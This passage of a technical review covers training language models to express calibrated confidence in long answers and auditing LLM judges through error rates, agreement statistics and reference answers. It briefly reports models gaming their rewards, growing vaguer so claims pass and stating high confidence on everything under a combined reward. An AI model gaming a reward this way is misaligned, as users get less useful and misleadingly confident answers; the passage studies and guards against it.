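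They also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to grade itself, training it on GPT-4's scores and explanations. On ASQA, ECE-M rose from 30.3% to 32.4% and the correlation fell from 18.1% to 13.6%. When the training data also included answers to the questions, ECE-M dropped to 20.2% and the correlation rose to 23.9%. These results come from one small, very old model, but they show that adding a judge's scores to the training data doesn't reliably improve calibration.

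### Confidence as a guide for the reader

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration through the decisions people make after reading a model's text. In one example, a doctor reads a model's clinical note, forecasts what condition the patient has, and chooses a treatment. The model is calibrated if such forecasts are calibrated, meaning that answers to which readers assign a 70% probability are right 70% of the time.

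This definition turns a long-answer problem back into a short-answer one. Band and colleagues took trivia questions with known answers and had the model write a paragraph about each topic. A reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. If the reader gives the right answer $y$ a probability of $f_y$, the reward is

$$R = \log f_y$$

A paragraph's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it leads the reader to put on the right answer, so 60% earns −0.51 and 5% earns −3.0. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its text leads the reader to the true probabilities.

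Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on summaries written by a larger model, each of which combined many sampled paragraphs on the same topic into one. The summaries stated confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared in the samples. If 90% of the samples named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would express high confidence in Alt-J. They then trained the model further with the reward above, using small models as the readers because human readers would have cost too much.

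The resulting model had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than models trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy, and this held with human readers too. Its confidence statements also carried over to biographies, which it was not trained on. The approach needs no claim splitter to produce training labels, but it rewards only what helps answer the chosen question. If a paragraph contains other claims, the reward doesn't directly check the confidence attached to them.

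### Scoring each sentence with LoVeC

In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) train a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. They score sentences rather than claims because they don't have to split the answer into claims first and because people find sentence scores easier to interpret.

GPT-4o, the main judge, receives the sentences along with evidence from a Wikipedia page for two of the datasets and from the top ten Google results for the third. It is prompted to check each name, date and other detail, then rate each sentence from 0 to 10. A 0 means the sentence is completely incorrect, 4 to 6 means it mixes accurate and inaccurate information, and 10 means every fact is accurate.

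These ratings give partial credit, but the prompt for the model in training describes the score as how certain the model is that the sentence is correct. A sentence with several right facts and one wrong date might get an 8, even though it is not fully correct. A user who reads the trained model's 8 as "an 80% chance that this sentence is entirely true" may be misled.

Zhang and colleagues compare three training methods. Each starts with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning to teach the format, followed by one more pass with the method itself:

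- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate responses that carry GPT-4o's scores.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses pairs of responses with identical sentences. The preferred response has GPT-4o's scores, and the other has randomly chosen wrong ones.
- **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** has the model write several responses to each query and reinforces those with higher rewards. A frozen copy of the model grades the sentences, because calling GPT-4o throughout training would be too expensive.

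With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the GRPO reward for a sentence with factuality $f$ and stated confidence $c$ is proportional to

$$1 + \frac{f\log c + (1-f)\log(1-c)}{R_{\max}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is a constant that sets the scale. For any given $f$, the reward is highest at $c = f$. For a sentence rated 0.5, the log-loss is 0.69 if the model states 0.5 and 1.20 if it states 0.9. Smaller rewards for factual accuracy and correct formatting discourage the model from simply writing worse text that is easier to score.

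All the training data came from WildHallu, which covers 7,919 people, places and other topics that came up in chatbot conversations. Bios (183 people) and PopQA (a mix of topics) served only as test sets. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct under iterative tagging, where every method scores the same fixed text sentence by sentence. "Rank" is the Spearman correlation between confidence and factuality, which depends only on the order of the values, not their size. Zhang and colleagues use ECE-M as the calibration error, although their model gives one score per sentence rather than a distribution. All values are percentages.

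| Method | WildHallu ECE-M | WildHallu rank | Bios ECE-M | Bios rank | PopQA ECE-M | PopQA rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.0 | 9.1 | 24.1 | 1.2 | 23.7 | 4.9 |
| LUQ | 21.5 | 56.8 | 29.5 | 63.8 | 23.2 | 62.5 |
| SFT | 15.2 | 51.1 | 25.8 | 56.0 | 25.9 | 52.7 |
| DPO | 5.0 | 60.4 | 7.3 | 65.6 | 1.7 | 63.1 |
| GRPO | 2.5 | 57.0 | 4.2 | 64.7 | 6.2 | 62.8 |

LUQ is an earlier method that samples several responses and measures how well they agree. DPO and GRPO rank sentences about as well as LUQ, have far lower calibration error, and don't need extra samples. SFT learned to rank sentences but not to calibrate. It had a higher ECE-M than the untrained model on all three datasets, including the one it was trained on.

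GRPO does better than DPO on Bios, but not when each model writes its own text. In that case the calibration errors are 6.1 for DPO, 11.1 for GRPO and 26.1 for SFT, so it isn't clear whether DPO or GRPO is better overall.

### What LoVeC's SFT result shows about the labels

DPO used the same GPT-4o scores as SFT and did far better, so most of the gap has to come from the training method. SFT's poor results therefore do not show that the labels were bad. As explained earlier, imitation training can produce overconfidence even when the labels are accurate.

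Zhang and colleagues found another problem with SFT when they compared the models' most probable scores after a false sentence about MiniGPT4. GRPO's were 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order. SFT's were 0, 10, 1 and 4, which suggests that the model had not learned how the numbers are ordered. But changing the SFT loss to penalize distance from the label worsened calibration, raising ECE-M on WildHallu from 15.2% to 19.8%, so a failure to learn the order is probably not the full explanation.

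Zhang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o's labels with labels from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were training, which received the same kind of evidence. They report this test only for WildHallu:

| Method | ECE-M with GPT-4o labels | ECE-M with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% | 9.0% |
| DPO | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| GRPO | Not tested | 2.5% |

DPO did worse with the weaker judge, as expected, but SFT's calibration error improved. That could happen if Llama-3-8B graded more harshly than GPT-4o and so lowered an overconfident model's confidence, though the comparison doesn't establish this. SFT's rank correlation fell slightly, from 51.1% to 49.6%, so the new labels did not help it tell true sentences from false ones. A better calibration error after a change of judge is therefore weak evidence that the new judge is more accurate.

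The good DPO and GRPO results don't prove that the labels were right either. GPT-4o also graded the test sentences, so the test can't reveal mistakes that DPO learned from GPT-4o. The GRPO result is slightly stronger evidence because GRPO learned from one judge and did well according to another. But both judges relied on the same kind of retrieved evidence, so a wrong or missing page could mislead them both.

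As a check on the judge, two annotators rated 312 sentences from 50 WildHallu responses, using the same instructions as GPT-4o. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with each other, and GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.88 with their average. This is strong agreement about which sentences are more accurate, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o is too lenient. If people gave three sentences 4, 6 and 8 and the judge gave them 6, 8 and 10, the correlation would be perfect, but every label would be 0.2 too high. For confidence labels, the average difference between the judge's ratings and people's would be at least as useful to report as the correlation.

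### Splitting an answer into claims

Labelling each claim gives "70% confident" its clearest meaning, because a single claim is usually either right or wrong. But someone has to decide what counts as one claim. The sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prizes in Physics in 1903 and Chemistry in 1912" is wrong only about the second date, which should be 1911, so how much credit it gets depends on how it is divided into claims.

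| How the splitter divides the sentence | Right claims | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| One claim per prize | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Separate claims for each prize and each date | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The judge made no mistakes in these rows. The label changed only because the splitter changed, so labels from different splitters aren't comparable. A developer should use the same splitter for training and testing.

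Splitters also make errors. They can drop a claim, count the same fact twice, or combine facts wrongly into a claim that isn't in the answer. They can also separate a claim from its context, as in "She won it in 1903", so that the judge can't identify "she". An audit of verdicts alone would miss dropped claims because the judge never received them, so people have to compare the list of claims with the original answer.

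*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) avoids some of these problems by having the model list its claims before it writes the final text. The model first reasons about the question, then lists each claim with a confidence from 0 to 1. A final prompt turns the list into prose. During training, automated checks require each claim to be relevant to the question, verifiable without further context, and faithful to the model's reasoning. A response that fails any check gets a reward of −1. This method doesn't need a splitter to interpret finished prose, but turning the list into prose could still change a claim after the model has assigned its confidence.

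The confidence labels come from VeriScore, a tool that compares claims with retrieved evidence. Another language model then rewrites the confidence scores, aiming for above 0.8 if the evidence supports the claim, about 0.5 if it is inconclusive, and near 0 if it doesn't support it. The 0.5 target is chosen rather than measured, and claims without clear evidence need not be right half the time. For example, an obscure but true fact may have no page that confirms it.

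Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, handle such cases differently. Part of their reward for research reports is the share of citations that support the claims attached to them, and they leave out citations that the judge can't settle. Suppose a judge finds six claims supported, one unsupported and three inconclusive:

| Treatment of inconclusive claims | Average label |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6/7 = 0.86 |
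| Count each as half right | 7.5/10 = 0.75 |
| Count them as wrong | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The first and last rows differ by more than many good and bad confidence methods do. To choose a row, a labeller can have people research a sample of the inconclusive claims and use the share that turn out to be true.

Liu and Wang's results partly resemble LoVeC's. On a biography test, the model's ECE rose from 0.124 before training to 0.361 after supervised fine-tuning. It fell to 0.195 after training on preference pairs with the same claims but corrected confidence scores. A final stage rewarded accuracy, and ECE was 0.189 afterward. Liu and Wang applied this reward only to the words of the claims, to protect calibration. When they tried to train accuracy and calibration with a single reward, the model could score well by assigning high confidence to everything.

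By the end, the share of correct claims in the biographies had risen from 45.7% to 65.9%, but confidence had become less well calibrated and AUROC had fallen from 0.691 to 0.676. Both measures improved on FactBench, another set of long-answer questions, where ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. So claim-level labels can improve confidence, but not on every dataset.

### Vague claims and omissions

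If every claim counts equally, a model can raise its claim labels by being vague. For example, it could replace "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911", which might be false, with "Curie made important contributions to science", which is almost certain to pass.

Band and colleagues saw this in their biography test, which covered 500 people. To their surprise, a model they had only fine-tuned on summaries made a higher share of accurate claims than one they had trained specifically for factual accuracy. They attribute this to its less precise claims, which still counted as correct. In one example, the final model was unsure whether the racing-car designer Rory Byrne came from Ireland or Scotland, but was "certain" that he had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars.

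Band and colleagues removed subjective claims before computing accuracy. This helps with empty praise, but a vague claim can be objective, such as "Curie was born in the nineteenth century". The confidence in such a claim may be perfectly calibrated, even though the user learns less from it than from a specific one. Calibration metrics won't show a change in how specific the answers are, so a developer needs to measure that separately.

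Omissions cause a similar problem. A claim average covers only what the answer contains, so a biography with one true claim gets a label of 1. To penalize what is missing, the judge needs a list of claims that a good answer should include. Suppose the list has twenty claims, and the seven right claims in the Curie paragraph are all on it:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.70, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{7}{20} = 0.35, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.70 \times 0.35}{0.70 + 0.35} \approx 0.47$$

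The F1 score combines precision and recall and is a reasonable grade for the answer. But it is a poor confidence label, because a user who sees "47% confident" would think the answer is more likely wrong than right, even though 70% of its claims are true. Training confidence on precision and reporting recall separately is clearer.

Grading against a reference list also has to account for how much a user realistically wants. In one of the datasets that Huang and colleagues use, the reference answers are lists of entities, and some of the lists are very long. They give full recall to any answer with at least five correct entities, so a model that names five films by a prolific director doesn't lose credit for leaving out forty more.

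Liu and Wang take the opposite precaution and discourage padding. In their accuracy stage, each claim costs 0.6 points and each right claim earns 1. A claim with probability $p$ of being right therefore changes the expected reward by

$$p - 0.6$$

and the model gains from including it only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. A higher cost would produce shorter and safer answers. To check that the model hadn't simply stopped saying things, Liu and Wang measured recall on FactRBench, which supplies lists of reference claims, and found it competitive with the original model's.

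LoVeC has no reference list, but Zhang and colleagues checked whether training had shortened the responses. On WildHallu, the original model averaged 134 words, the GRPO model 131 and the DPO model 134. Average factuality stayed between 0.72 and 0.74. This rules out shortening the responses, the crudest way of gaming the labels, but responses can become vaguer without getting shorter.

### Score inflation without a reference

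Some long answers can't be reduced to claims because part of their value lies in their organization or analysis. Judge models usually score these answers as a whole on a rubric, and they tend to score too high without a reference answer.

Xie and colleagues trained research agents, which are models that search the web and write reports. At first, their judge rated each criterion separately as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The score was close to 1 in about half the cases, which made good and bad reports very hard to tell apart. Training a model on such scores as confidence labels would teach it to state near-certainty about half its reports, whatever their quality.

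Xie and colleagues suspect that the judge's scores were too high because it had nothing to compare the reports with. They next gave the judge a second report, written by a stronger model, and asked only which was better. But the model in training lost nearly every comparison, so almost all the scores were 0.

Their final method shows the judge both reports and has it rate each one from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted combination gives each report a total between 0 and 1, written $J$, and the score is

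$$\text{Score} = \frac{J_{\text{candidate}}}{J_{\text{candidate}} + J_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the candidate answer gets 0.72 and the reference gets 0.80, the score is 0.47. A score of 0.5 means the two are equally good. Because most scores fall in a narrow band, Xie and colleagues convert them into five reward levels. A score of 0.5 or higher earns a reward of 1, a score below 0.425 earns 0, and the 0.47 in this example earns 0.5.

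They added the reference and switched to a finer rating scale at the same time, without testing the changes separately, so the finer scale may explain part of the improvement. Still, showing the judge a reference takes little extra effort and is the usual practice for short answers.

The resulting score works as a training reward but not as a confidence label. The candidate in the example met 72% of the weighted criteria, yet its score is 0.47 and its reward 0.5, and both would change if a different model had written the reference. A developer who wants a confidence label that users can interpret could show the judge the reference for comparison and use the candidate's own rating, 0.72. The developer would first have to check that label against human ratings, because showing the reference may reduce the inflation in the judge's ratings without removing it.

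## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

The usual way to check a judge is to have people grade some of the same answers and compare their verdicts with the judge's. These answers form an audit set, which yields two error rates. The false-acceptance rate, $a$, is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct. The false-rejection rate, $b$, is the share of right answers that it marks incorrect:

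$$a = \frac{\text{false acceptances}}{\text{all wrong answers}}, \qquad b = \frac{\text{false rejections}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

A developer needs both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, because the judge's errors put a label of 1 on some wrong answers and a label of 0 on some right ones.

### Building an audit set

The audited answers should come from the same model, question set and judge prompt as the training labels, because changing any of these can change the error rates. A simple random sample will work, but if the model is usually right, the sample will contain few of the wrong answers needed to estimate $a$. The developer doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, but can use the judge's verdicts to draw one sample from the accepted answers and another from the rejected ones.

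The developer then has to scale the results back up to the full set. Suppose the judge accepts 7,000 of 10,000 answers, and people grade 200 from each group:

| Judge's verdict | All answers | Audited | Judge wrong | Estimated errors in full set | Estimated sound verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,000 | 200 | 12 (6%) | 420 false acceptances | 6,580 |
| Incorrect | 3,000 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 450 false rejections | 2,550 |

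The full set therefore has about 420 + 2,550 = 2,970 wrong answers and 450 + 6,580 = 7,030 right ones, so

$$a = \frac{420}{2970} \approx 14\%, \qquad b = \frac{450}{7030} \approx 6\%$$

Using the raw counts from the 400 audited answers would give an $a$ of 7% and a $b$ of 14%, which is almost exactly backwards. (If the judge can also answer "not attempted", those answers need a small sample of their own, to check that it isn't discarding guesses.)

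Human graders should see the same question, reference, answer and grading rules as the judge, but not its verdict, which could sway them. At least two people should grade each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements, unless a trial shows that people nearly always agree. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had three people grade 1,200 answers to trivia questions and took the majority verdict as the truth. On average, each person agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time, so the researchers used one person per answer for the rest of the study.

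Relying on one human marker would have been riskier in physics. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had three people mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. All three gave the same mark on only 76.7% of them. Two agreed on another 20.5%, and all three differed on the remaining 2.8%, for which the researchers used the rounded average.

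Even rare human mistakes can badly distort $a$. For example, a judge that never errs might grade 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while people misgrade 2% of each kind. The people mark 18 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right, so they count 116 answers as wrong. The judge accepted 18 of those, so its measured $a$ is 15.5%, although its true $a$ is 0.

To catch mistakes in the human verdicts, someone should re-read every answer on which people and the judge disagree, and some on which they agree, without knowing whose verdict is whose. Reviewing only the disagreements can lower the judge's measured error rates but can't raise them. A developer who then uses the audit set to improve the judge's prompt needs a fresh set to measure the new error rates.

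Two simple tests can reveal some of a judge's faults without any human grading. Thakur and colleagues gave judges an exact copy of the reference answer, which they should always accept, and also answered every question with "Yes" or "Sure", which they should always reject. Many judges sometimes rejected the copied reference. Llama-2 70B accepted a significant number of the meaningless replies, even though it agreed with people fairly well on real answers. These tests cost almost nothing, so they are worth running before paying people to grade.

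### How many answers to audit

If people grade $n$ wrong answers, the 95% margin of error on $a$ is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 100 wrong answers and a true $a$ of 10%, the margin is 5.9 percentage points, so the audit could easily estimate $a$ at anything from 4% to 16%. With 400 wrong answers, the margin is 2.9 points. Only wrong answers count towards $n$, so if the model is right 90% of the time, a random audit needs about 1,000 answers to include 100 wrong ones.

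The margins are harder to calculate when accepted and rejected answers are sampled separately. The easiest way is to redraw both samples with replacement a few thousand times, recompute $a$ and $b$ each time, and look at the spread. In the example above, the margin is about 7 points for $a$ and 2 points for $b$. Almost all the uncertainty in $a$ comes from the accepted answers, because each false acceptance in the audit represents 35 in the full set. A developer who wants a better estimate of $a$ should therefore audit more accepted answers.

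The simple formula is unreliable when there are very few errors. If the judge accepts none of 100 wrong answers, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. An audit also needs enough answers from each subject to detect differences between subjects. Kapoor and colleagues' GPT-4 judge, for example, did far worse in philosophy than in the other four subjects they checked.

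### Why percent agreement is not enough

Many papers report only how often the judge and people agree. A legal study shows how much this can hide. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected 876 questions about South Korean fire-safety rules, along with official answers from the National Fire Agency. GPT-4o answered questions from this set and also served as the judge, and two of the researchers graded its answers independently. As shares of the audited answers, the results were:

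| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of the answers. But

$$a = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 27.1} \approx 3\%, \qquad b = \frac{10.8}{10.8 + 61.2} = 15\%$$

so it almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about one right answer in seven. It put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%.

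If the judge's two kinds of error were swapped, with 10.8% false acceptances and 0.9% false rejections, agreement would still be 88.3%, but $a$ would be 39% and $b$ about 1%. A model trained on the swapped judge's labels would learn to trust wrong answers, whereas one trained on the original judge's labels would learn to doubt right ones.

The estimate of $a$ in this study is also less certain than it looks. Chae and colleagues report percentages rather than counts. If they audited 200 answers, for example, 56 would have been wrong, and the 3% would come from about two false acceptances. The true rate could then plausibly be between 1% and 12%.

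### Agreement beyond chance

A judge that accepted every answer in the legal study would agree with people 72% of the time without reading anything. Chance-corrected measures try to account for this. They take the observed agreement $p_o$ and the agreement $p_e$ that two graders would reach by chance, and compute

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Cohen's kappa, the measure that Ahmad and colleagues used, and Scott's pi both follow this formula but calculate $p_e$ differently. If the judge accepts a share $j$ of the answers and people accept a share $h$, then

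$$p_e^{\text{kappa}} = jh + (1-j)(1-h), \qquad p_e^{\text{pi}} = \left(\frac{j+h}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{j+h}{2}\right)^2$$

Kappa allows the judge and people to have different acceptance rates, while pi assumes a shared one. The choice makes little difference when the rates are similar. In the legal study, the judge's rate $j$ is 0.621 and the human rate $h$ is 0.720, so $p_e$ is about 0.55 for kappa and 0.56 for pi, and both scores are 0.74. Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an early version of their paper, then switched to pi because of theoretical objections to kappa. The two human raters in the legal study had a kappa of 0.88 with each other, so the judge was clearly less reliable than a second person.

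These scores are better than percent agreement for comparing judges on the same answers, but they can't replace $a$ and $b$. They don't show which way the errors go, so the reversed judge above has a kappa of 0.67, not far from the real judge's 0.74. They also depend on how often the answering model is right. If the legal judge kept its $a$ of 3% and $b$ of 15% but graded a model that was right 95% of the time, its kappa would fall to 0.35.

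A very high agreement figure needs context. Goloburda and colleagues found perfect agreement on ambiguous questions, but the models almost never asked for clarification, so a judge that marked every answer incorrect would have done nearly as well.

### Thakur and colleagues' leniency model

Thakur and colleagues' study is a useful baseline, although its judges are now well out of date. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Eleven language models and two string-matching rules then judged the answers. The researchers chose trivia because people agree on which answers are correct, so when a judge disagrees with them, the judge is usually wrong.

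The best three judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, reached a Scott's pi of 0.87 or 0.88, compared with 0.96 for people. Percent agreement was a poor guide to quality, because some judges agreed with people more than 90% of the time but misjudged a model's accuracy by over 10 points. Judges with a pi above 0.8 were off by at most about 5 points.

A judge can also rank models well while grading individual answers badly. The rule that accepts any reply containing a reference answer had a pi of only 0.64, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

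To measure leniency, Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge gives the correct verdict with probability $P_c$. The rest of the time it ignores the truth and marks the answer "correct" with probability $P_+$. A value of $P_+$ above 0.5 means the judge leans towards accepting. Under this model, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it fails to give the correct verdict and then happens to say "correct", so

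$$a = (1-P_c)\,P_+, \qquad b = (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

and, going the other way,

$$P_c = 1 - a - b, \qquad P_+ = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The two parameters therefore contain the same information as $a$ and $b$. The last two columns below apply the formulas to the fitted values:

| Judge | Scott's pi | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Implied $a$ | Implied $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
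| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 23% | 3% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Seven of the eight judges lean towards accepting answers. The exception is JudgeLM, which was trained specifically for judging. The legal judge is also strict, with a $P_+$ of about 0.18.

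The fitted values are only a rough guide. Thakur and colleagues also found that the best judges tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances. That can happen with a lenient judge if most of the answers are right. But with the fitted values for Llama-3 70B, more than 90% of the answers would have to be right, which seems too high when some of them came from small Llama-2 models. Anyone with an audit set can count the errors directly instead of fitting a model.

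A single $a$ also averages over different kinds of mistakes. Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type and found that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, caught 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of those that were incomplete. Listing the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", for example, is incomplete because it omits the numbers that identify the last three. If training makes a model's answers vaguer, the judge's $a$ could rise even though the judge hasn't changed.

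### Why error rates differ between tasks

More recent results vary just as much. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small judges, with at most 14 billion parameters, on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge graded 64,824 answers, and a program determined the truth by comparing final answers. The table sets their best judge, Phi-4, beside judges from other studies:

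| Task | Judge | Agreement | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (Laddha and colleagues) | Phi-4 | 98.5% | Not broken down |
| Factual questions with one answer (Goloburda and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 98.0% | Not broken down |
| All eight question sets (Laddha and colleagues) | Phi-4 | 89.6% | 60–65% false acceptances |
| Fire-safety law (Chae and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 88.3% | 92% false rejections |
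| Sentence completion (Laddha and colleagues) | Phi-4 | 79.5% | Not broken down |
| Questions about videos (Ahmad and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | About even |

Agreement is highest when the reference is a single name or number, because the judge only has to check for a match. In the legal study, the reference was a written explanation, and a correct answer could contain more or less detail. Chae and colleagues found that the judge often rejected answers more specific than a short official answer. It also accepted some generic answers that did not name the relevant body, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

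The sentence-completion result is harder to explain. Laddha and colleagues attribute it to the common sense the task requires, but the judge was given the correct option. Their five best judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.8%, whether or not they had room to reason, which is suspiciously uniform. One possible cause is the grading program, which counts an answer as wrong if it can't extract a final choice. A judge that correctly accepted such an answer would appear to have falsely accepted it. If this happened often, the 60–65% figure is too high.

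That figure also isn't a false-acceptance rate, since it is a share of the judge's errors rather than of the wrong answers. On the arithmetic questions, the two answering models were right 95.5% and 82.5% of the time, so about 11% of the answers were wrong. Phi-4 misgraded 1.55% of them all. If 62% of those errors were false acceptances, then

$$a \approx \frac{0.62 \times 1.55}{11} \approx 9\%, \qquad b \approx \frac{0.38 \times 1.55}{89} \approx 0.7\%$$

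A judge with 98.5% agreement could therefore still accept one in eleven wrong answers. The actual split on arithmetic may differ, but the same thing can happen whenever wrong answers are rare.

The judge's error rate also depends on its settings. Laddha and colleagues compared verdicts of at most ten tokens with verdicts that followed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. On a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better with the short verdict. The researchers found that a judge reasoning at length sometimes followed the plausible steps in a wrong solution and accepted it. An instruction to be lenient cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10 points but barely affected Qwen3-14B. Each configuration therefore needs its own audit, even with the same underlying model.

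### When people disagree about quality

For graded credit, $a$ and $b$ don't apply, and researchers usually report the average gap between the judge's scores and people's. This gap can be small even when scorers disagree about which answers are better, as Yeadon and colleagues' essay results show. Five people marked 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays, on a scale from 0 to 100. Any two markers' scores for the same script differed by 6.8 marks on average, but the markers barely agreed on which scripts were better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.05.

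Five language models then marked the scripts. Their average mark differed from the average human mark by 13.4 points. Adding marking guidance and example scripts with their human marks reduced the gap to 3.2 points. This was smaller than the gap between individual human markers, but it is easier to be close to the average of five people than to any one of them. The models still didn't rank the scripts as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from chance.

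The models had learned from the examples what a typical mark looks like. Their marks averaged 64, close to the human average of 66, but varied less. If these marks were used as confidence labels, most essays would get a label near 0.64 regardless of quality. An audit of graded scores therefore needs to measure the rank correlation between judge and human scores as well as the gap between their averages. It also needs to compare both with how well people agree with each other, because a better judge won't fix the labels if people can't rank the answers consistently.

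### What the reference answer does

The physics study also tested the reference answer directly. On the 1,151 school and textbook questions, all answered by GPT-3.5, each judge marked the answers three times: without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 had made the false solutions by corrupting the correct ones, for instance by flipping a sign or introducing a factor-of-ten error. The table gives the average gap from the human mark, as a share of the marks available:

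| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |

Giving the judges the correct solution helped all five. Yeadon and colleagues counted the answers to which every judge gave full marks and people gave zero. There were 13 without the solution and 2 with it. Most of the 13 had plausible numbers and units but the wrong value, which the judges could check once they had the solution.

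The opposite error, in which every judge gave zero to an answer that people gave full marks, rose slightly from 9 cases to 12. In one of the original 9, GPT-3.5 calculated that a soccer field is 9.361 yards longer than an American football field. The textbook gives 9.4, and people accepted the difference as rounding, but the judges gave no marks even though they had no solution to compare it with. They also rejected reasonable estimates and valid explanations that were worded differently. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that giving the judges a solution adds to these errors because it acts as a stricter template.

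These counts are so small that a rise from 9 to 12 could easily be chance. The prompt also changed along with the solution, instructing the judges to be strict about what earned credit, so the solution may not be the only cause. Still, the legal judge made the same kind of mistake. An explicit numerical tolerance, like those described earlier for short answers, should prevent some of these false rejections.

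When the judges had a false solution, they took away between 29% and 60% of the marks, on average, from the 652 answers to which people gave full marks. When they had a correct solution or none, they took away only about 4% to 12%. The judges evidently relied on the reference more than on what they had learned about physics, even though they could mark most of these answers well without it.

Faulty references are a problem for audits too, because people who grade against them may make the same mistakes as the judge, and those mistakes will count as agreement. At least some auditors should check the reference against an independent source. The share of bad references is worth reporting separately, because a better judge would not remove the errors they cause.

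Judges usually grade less accurately without a reference answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect and compared those labels with the judges' labels. The judges struggled on questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people was high. Adding a correct reference written by a person helped so much that the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people better than GPT-4o did with model-written references.

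Their result suggests another way to divide an audit set. The developer can first have the judge answer each question without seeing the reference, then calculate $a$ and $b$ separately for the questions it got right and wrong. The questions the judge gets wrong are likely to be hard for the trained model too, so low confidence matters most on them. If $a$ is much higher on these questions, the overall rate will make their labels look more reliable than they are.

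## Errors that depend on how an answer is written

A judge's error rates can change with an answer's wording even when the content stays the same. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in a confident tone and 100 with hedges such as "I think", and 70 in each group are right. The judge misgrades 10 answers in each group, but those errors can fall in different ways:

| Judge's errors | Confident answers labelled 1 | Hedged answers labelled 1 | Overall $a$ | Overall $b$ |
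|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false acceptances and 5 false rejections in each group | 70 | 70 | 17% | 7% |
| 10 false acceptances of confident answers, 10 false rejections of hedged ones | 80 | 60 | 17% | 7% |

These two cases look the same in an audit that reports only overall error rates. But in the second case, the labels train the model to state 80% when its answer sounds sure and 60% when it hedges, although 70% is right for both. The model can learn this because the wording of its answer is in its context when it states its confidence. Grading each answer several times and averaging the verdicts doesn't fix the labels, because the error is systematic.

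Feng and colleagues derive a formula for how far such errors distort a comparison between two confidence methods, A and B. If the methods state confidences $p_{Ai}$ and $p_{Bi}$ for answer $i$, the judge's score is $s_i$, and the human verdict is $Y_i$, then using the judge's labels changes A's Brier score minus B's by

$$-\frac{2}{n}\sum_i (p_{Ai}-p_{Bi})(s_i-Y_i)$$

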